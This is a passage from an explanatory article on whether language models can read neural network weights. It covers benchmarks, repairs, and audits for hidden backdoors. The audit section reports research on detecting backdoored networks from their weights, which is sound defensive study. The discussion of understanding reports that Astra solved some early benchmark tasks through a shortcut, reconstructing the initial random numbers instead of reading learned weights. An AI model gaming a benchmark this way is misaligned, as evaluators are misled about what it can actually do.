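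| Transformers, news articles | 0.914 | 0.885 | 0.916 |

HiddenProbe ranks first in all seven collections, though on news articles its lead is within the margin of error. Methods that use only the final outputs beat those that read the weights in four of the seven. HiddenProbe's lead over the best weight reader is largest for CIFAR-10 networks with varied architectures, where it ranks 97% of pairs correctly and the weight reader 94%. Sarangi and colleagues attribute this to changes of architecture affecting the weights more than the outputs. Kendall's correlation measures only the ranking, so these figures don't show how far a predicted accuracy is from the true one.

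There seems to be little reason to read a network's weights to estimate its average accuracy if one can run the network. In smooth networks, enough outputs contain all the information about the function that the weights do. Sarangi and colleagues prove that a suitable reader can approximate any continuous property from 2q + 1 outputs, but they don't show how many example networks it would take to train one. Their result also doesn't strictly cover test accuracy, which isn't continuous because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can change the predicted label.

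Reading weights is still worthwhile because probes can miss the spike, which must be somewhere in the weights. The spike could be a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. Given the cryptographic results mentioned earlier, it is uncertain whether any model that reads the weights can find it.

### Giving the weights to a language model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, an MIT blog post published on November 2, 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that a language model could read weights without any training for the task. They printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what each network did. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes the approach as replacing an editing algorithm with a language model that decides what to inspect and what to write.

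Four of the networks played simple video games. They are classifiers in the sense used here because they assign each game position one of a fixed set of moves. Astra named all four games without tools or a list of candidates, and was 99% confident that a network with 17,253 weights played Breakout. It also identified the shapes that three image generators drew and the languages that three small text models were trained on. It failed all four times when asked which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning which one agreed with the user's suggestions. It got all three pairs right once it could also see which words the models attended to.

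The post drew criticism within a day. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, pointed out that the game networks' inputs were squares of the board, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of code turn the first layer into a map of the board, and he thinks most people could recognize at least three of the games from it. In Breakout, the agent's weights lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the post mixes experiments in which Astra read raw numbers with others in which it wrote Python programs to analyze them.

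Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praised the release of complete logs but considered the reading experiments weaker than the ones in which Astra edited or wrote networks. The reading experiments involved three or four correct answers on toy problems, and guessing would get three pairs right one time in eight.

### Testing whether the answers come from the weights

A language model that has read descriptions of thousands of public datasets may guess the right answer from a few clues. Ahmed tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude received every weight as text, with no tools and no way to run the network.

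Claude named CIFAR-10 correctly and found that the last layer's weights separate outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six. In the standard order, those four are the vehicles and the rest are animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the new grouping but still assumed the standard order, so it read automobile and truck as deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

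Unfamiliar datasets had a similar effect. Claude mistook Japanese characters for MNIST digits, and said that all three networks trained on photographs of fast food had been trained on CIFAR-10. Another classifier labeled satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude was 70% confident that this classifier recognized animals, and read its output for trees as "frog", partly because a feature that responds to green raised that output.

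Claude got some calculations right. For example, it correctly inferred that one network had trained for about three steps. Batch normalization layers keep a running average of the variance of their signals, which by default starts at 1 and retains 90% of its old value at each training step, and Claude saw values near 0.9³ = 0.729. Ahmed concludes that Claude does accurate arithmetic near the network's inputs and outputs and fills in the meaning from familiar datasets. Most of the tests were single runs, and following 125,000 weights through a network without a calculator may be too much for any reader.

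Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the whole MIT study with Claude Opus 5.5 and new networks, fixed the grading rules in advance and ran most tests several times. Claude recognized all ten untrained networks as untrained. It named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts, although the inputs were 128 bytes of the console's memory rather than a picture of the board. For Breakout, it found the bytes with the largest weights and recognized them from published lists as the positions of the ball and paddle. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but remembered no list that matched, and it failed in all five attempts.

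When asked about training data, Claude mostly answered from its expectations. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and padded them all to eight inputs and four outputs to hide which was which. That shape happened to match a task called LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. A second shape happened to match another benchmark, which Claude wrongly named in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven, it noticed that some inputs were unused and answered correctly.

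In another test, Kundu gave Claude the middle layers of text models trained on Python code, romanized Japanese and English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. But each time it also found the attention head that copies repeated text, using matrix calculations published by interpretability researchers. The weights of the middle layers show what a head does far more directly than they show the language of the training data.

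### A benchmark with exact answers

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani tested this difference on a larger scale with WEBench, a benchmark of 210 tasks on small networks. The tasks include reading a property, finding a fault, repairing damage and merging two networks. Astra could write programs to analyze the weights, but it could not train anything and could run a network at most 50 times. It succeeded in 1,218 of 1,461 attempts, or 83%.

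| What determines the correct answer | Passed |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 |
| Behavior on real data that Astra did not see | 514 of 742 |

The perfect score includes some demanding problems. In one, Astra proved the largest output of a six-layer ReLU network in exact fractions. In another, Astra had to find how many steps each output of a network with six counters would take to repeat. The answer could exceed ten trillion steps, but one permitted run showed only 1,024. Astra read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights, combined the lengths with the Chinese remainder theorem, and passed all 20 attempts without running the network. However, many of the networks in this group had weights written by a program, which may be cleaner than trained weights.

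One success on trained classifiers shows how reading weights can replace testing. Two photo classifiers shared their early layers, and each had its own final part with 128 hidden ReLU units. Astra had to merge the two parts into a much smaller one that agreed with both, without seeing a photograph. It noticed that the features entering these units are never negative, and that about 110 of the 128 units in each part have no negative incoming weight or bias. Their weighted sums can't be negative either, so ReLU never changes them. For example, if h₁ and h₂ are never negative,

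ReLU(2h₁ + 3h₂ + 1) − 2·ReLU(h₁ + h₂) = h₂ + 1

Just as the two units reduced to one simple expression, Astra reduced about 110 units of each classifier to a small linear map. The argument holds for every possible photograph, and all 70 attempts passed. The task description included the helpful fact that some units were trained with non-negative weights.

Astra failed on a similar problem because it made a false assumption. It had to change the last layer of a classifier for 20 breeds of cat and dog so that it predicted ten new classes, each combining two breeds that look alike. Astra gave each new class the average of the two breeds' weights, or something close to it. Suppose breed A has weights (4, 0), breed B has weights (0, 4), and a photograph of A has features (1, 0). The original score for A is 4, but the averaged weights (2, 2) give a score of only 2, so another class with a score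 of 3 wins.

Taking the larger of the two weights in each position gives (4, 4) and a score of 4. As long as the features are never negative, this rule never scores a photograph lower than either breed's own weights did. It can also raise the scores of rival classes, but it passed on eight of the ten networks. Astra's averages, which it had not tested, failed on all ten. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani told Astra that the features are never negative, it found the better rule by itself and passed eight times.

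Nearly all of Astra's failures involved trained weights and unseen data. One task, similar to estimating a classifier's accuracy, is to decide which of ten proposed repairs bring a damaged classifier back above a required accuracy. When the repaired classifiers' accuracies were within three to six percentage points of the threshold, Astra passed 2 of 27 attempts. Testing the classifiers on a few hundred labeled photographs would be enough to decide most such cases.

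Newer models do much better on the hard tasks. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani chose 30 instances from ten tasks on which Astra had performed worst, and gave them to seven other models. Astra had passed 43% of them, and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 97%. On the 15 instances that depended on unseen photographs, the number of passes rose from one to 14. Claude Fable 5.2 passed about three quarters of the 30.

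Part of the increase comes from the selection, because choosing the instances where Astra did worst also selects those where it was unlucky. Astra had passed 59% of all instances of the same ten tasks, and if that is its true pass rate, the improvement is still large. The improvement also shows that the weights and a few runs contained enough information to solve tasks that Astra had failed. These results don't cover large networks, since the trained networks had at most about 400,000 parameters.

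### Does a correct reading count as understanding?

The case for saying that a language model understands part of a network is strongest where the model gives a reason that others can check. The merged classifier works because certain sums can't be negative, which is a fact about the weights and holds for every input. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found that the successful programs they reviewed reduce to established mathematics. If a person had noticed the same fact and drawn the same conclusion, we would say that the person understood that part of the network, and it would be odd not to say the same of a language model only because it isn't a person.

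But a correct answer often comes from something other than reading the learned weights. Claude's correct answer for CIFAR-10 seemed to show understanding until Ahmed changed the label order. In early versions of WEBench, Astra solved some tasks by using weights that training had not changed to reconstruct the random numbers training started from. After the benchmark's makers removed this shortcut, Astra's passes on the task of naming a classifier's shuffled outputs fell from four of five to none of five.

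A model's ability to write a working network is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model can read trained weights. Kundu found that every control network Claude wrote or repaired contained a textbook controller. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) argues that language models first solve the problem symbolically and then express the solution in weights. It examined 21 written models for language tasks, in which 99% of the parameters were exactly zero and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Trained weights look nothing like this, so skill at writing such networks need not help with reading ordinary ones. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* reports that, for simple games, models could express a strategy in Python before they could express one in weights.

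A reasonable test of whether a language model understands a network's weights is whether its answer changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. Reordering hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and Claude still named the right Atari game in six of eight attempts after Kundu did this. Moving the labels changes what each output means, and Claude failed that test. By this standard, language models understand parts of some networks, but their stated confidence doesn't reliably indicate which parts.

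Even a reader that passed every such test would not be a theory. An accurate reader of weights could still be as useful as thermometers were before anyone could explain heat. But people trusted thermometers because their readings agreed across many conditions, and so far there is reason to trust a reader of weights only on the networks it was tested on. Without a theory, nobody can predict where it will stop working. Its explanations may still help theorists, since each one that holds up is a result about a particular network, and some may hold for many more.

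### Repair

An engineer who repairs a network can test it afterward, and so can tolerate a mistaken diagnosis. The best-known example concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the model's weights, a Python session and a limited number of runs on practice problems. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the outputs of two layers and removed it by editing 0.016% of the weights. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. Maier notes that the edit removes an obstacle and adds no mathematical ability. With another edit, made using half as many practice runs, the model scored only 14.1%.

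Kundu's replication with Claude raised the score from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%. Claude changed the output layer rather than the internal direction, which made the model's word choices more random and altered how readily the model wrote "Wait" or finished its reasoning. The extra randomness alone raised the score to about 21%. Two quite different edits had similar benefits, so a successful repair doesn't confirm the explanation that came with it.

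Classifiers are harder to repair when the damage is subtle. In one WEBench task, further training on mislabeled photographs had damaged a good classifier, and Astra had to repair it without any photographs. Astra failed 31 of 43 times in the hardest version. It chose the size of every repair by judgment and never ran the repaired network. *WeightBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, concludes that language models still lack the precision to fix a specific problem or compress a large language model without causing serious damage elsewhere.

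### Audit

An auditor looking for a hidden backdoor usually has no way to test whether the reader's answer is wrong, so the reader's error rate matters much more. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about anomalies in the weights of small transformers. They trained it only on harmless faults, then tested it on backdoors. Given a random backdoored network and a random clean one, the reader ranked the backdoored one as more suspicious 93% of the time for one type of backdoor, and 81% of the time for a wider range that included attempts at concealment. Hand-designed statistical detectors worked well on the attacks they suited but failed on others. Kabra and colleagues consider scaling to realistic models the main open problem.

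Results for larger models conflict. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model received a one-page summary of how further training had changed the weights of the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3. It succeeded on all 17 pairs in which the backdoor changed where generated code sends its requests. Astra had failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights which version of the same model was sycophantic. Kundu's Claude succeeded in all six attempts, but Kundu had also supplied the vocabulary and the matrix that links it to the network. The two versions differed mainly in whether they copied the user's suggested answer, which is unusually easy to see in the weights.

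False alarms limit what an audit can achieve even when detection is good. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* describes an earlier auditing agent, which could query the models and see their training data. It flagged the model in 56.2% of its audits of harmful models, at a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 models of which ten are harmful, an auditor with those rates would flag about six of the harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones.

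Access to the weights may also add little when queries can cover the inputs that matter. On small networks for clinical prediction, Astra found planted relationships equally well from the networks' predictions and from their weights. Reading the weights is most valuable for behavior that ordinary inputs don't trigger, but the reading model's mistakes are also hardest to notice there.

An auditor can avoid trusting the model that reads the weights by asking it for evidence that a simple program can check. Some WEBench tasks worked this way. Astra had to decide whether two ReLU networks agree on a whole range of inputs, and supply either an input on which they differ or a certificate that they agree. It passed all 15 attempts. If a language model reports a backdoor, the auditor can ask for the trigger and run the network on it, but a report that the weights look clean can't be checked this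 way.
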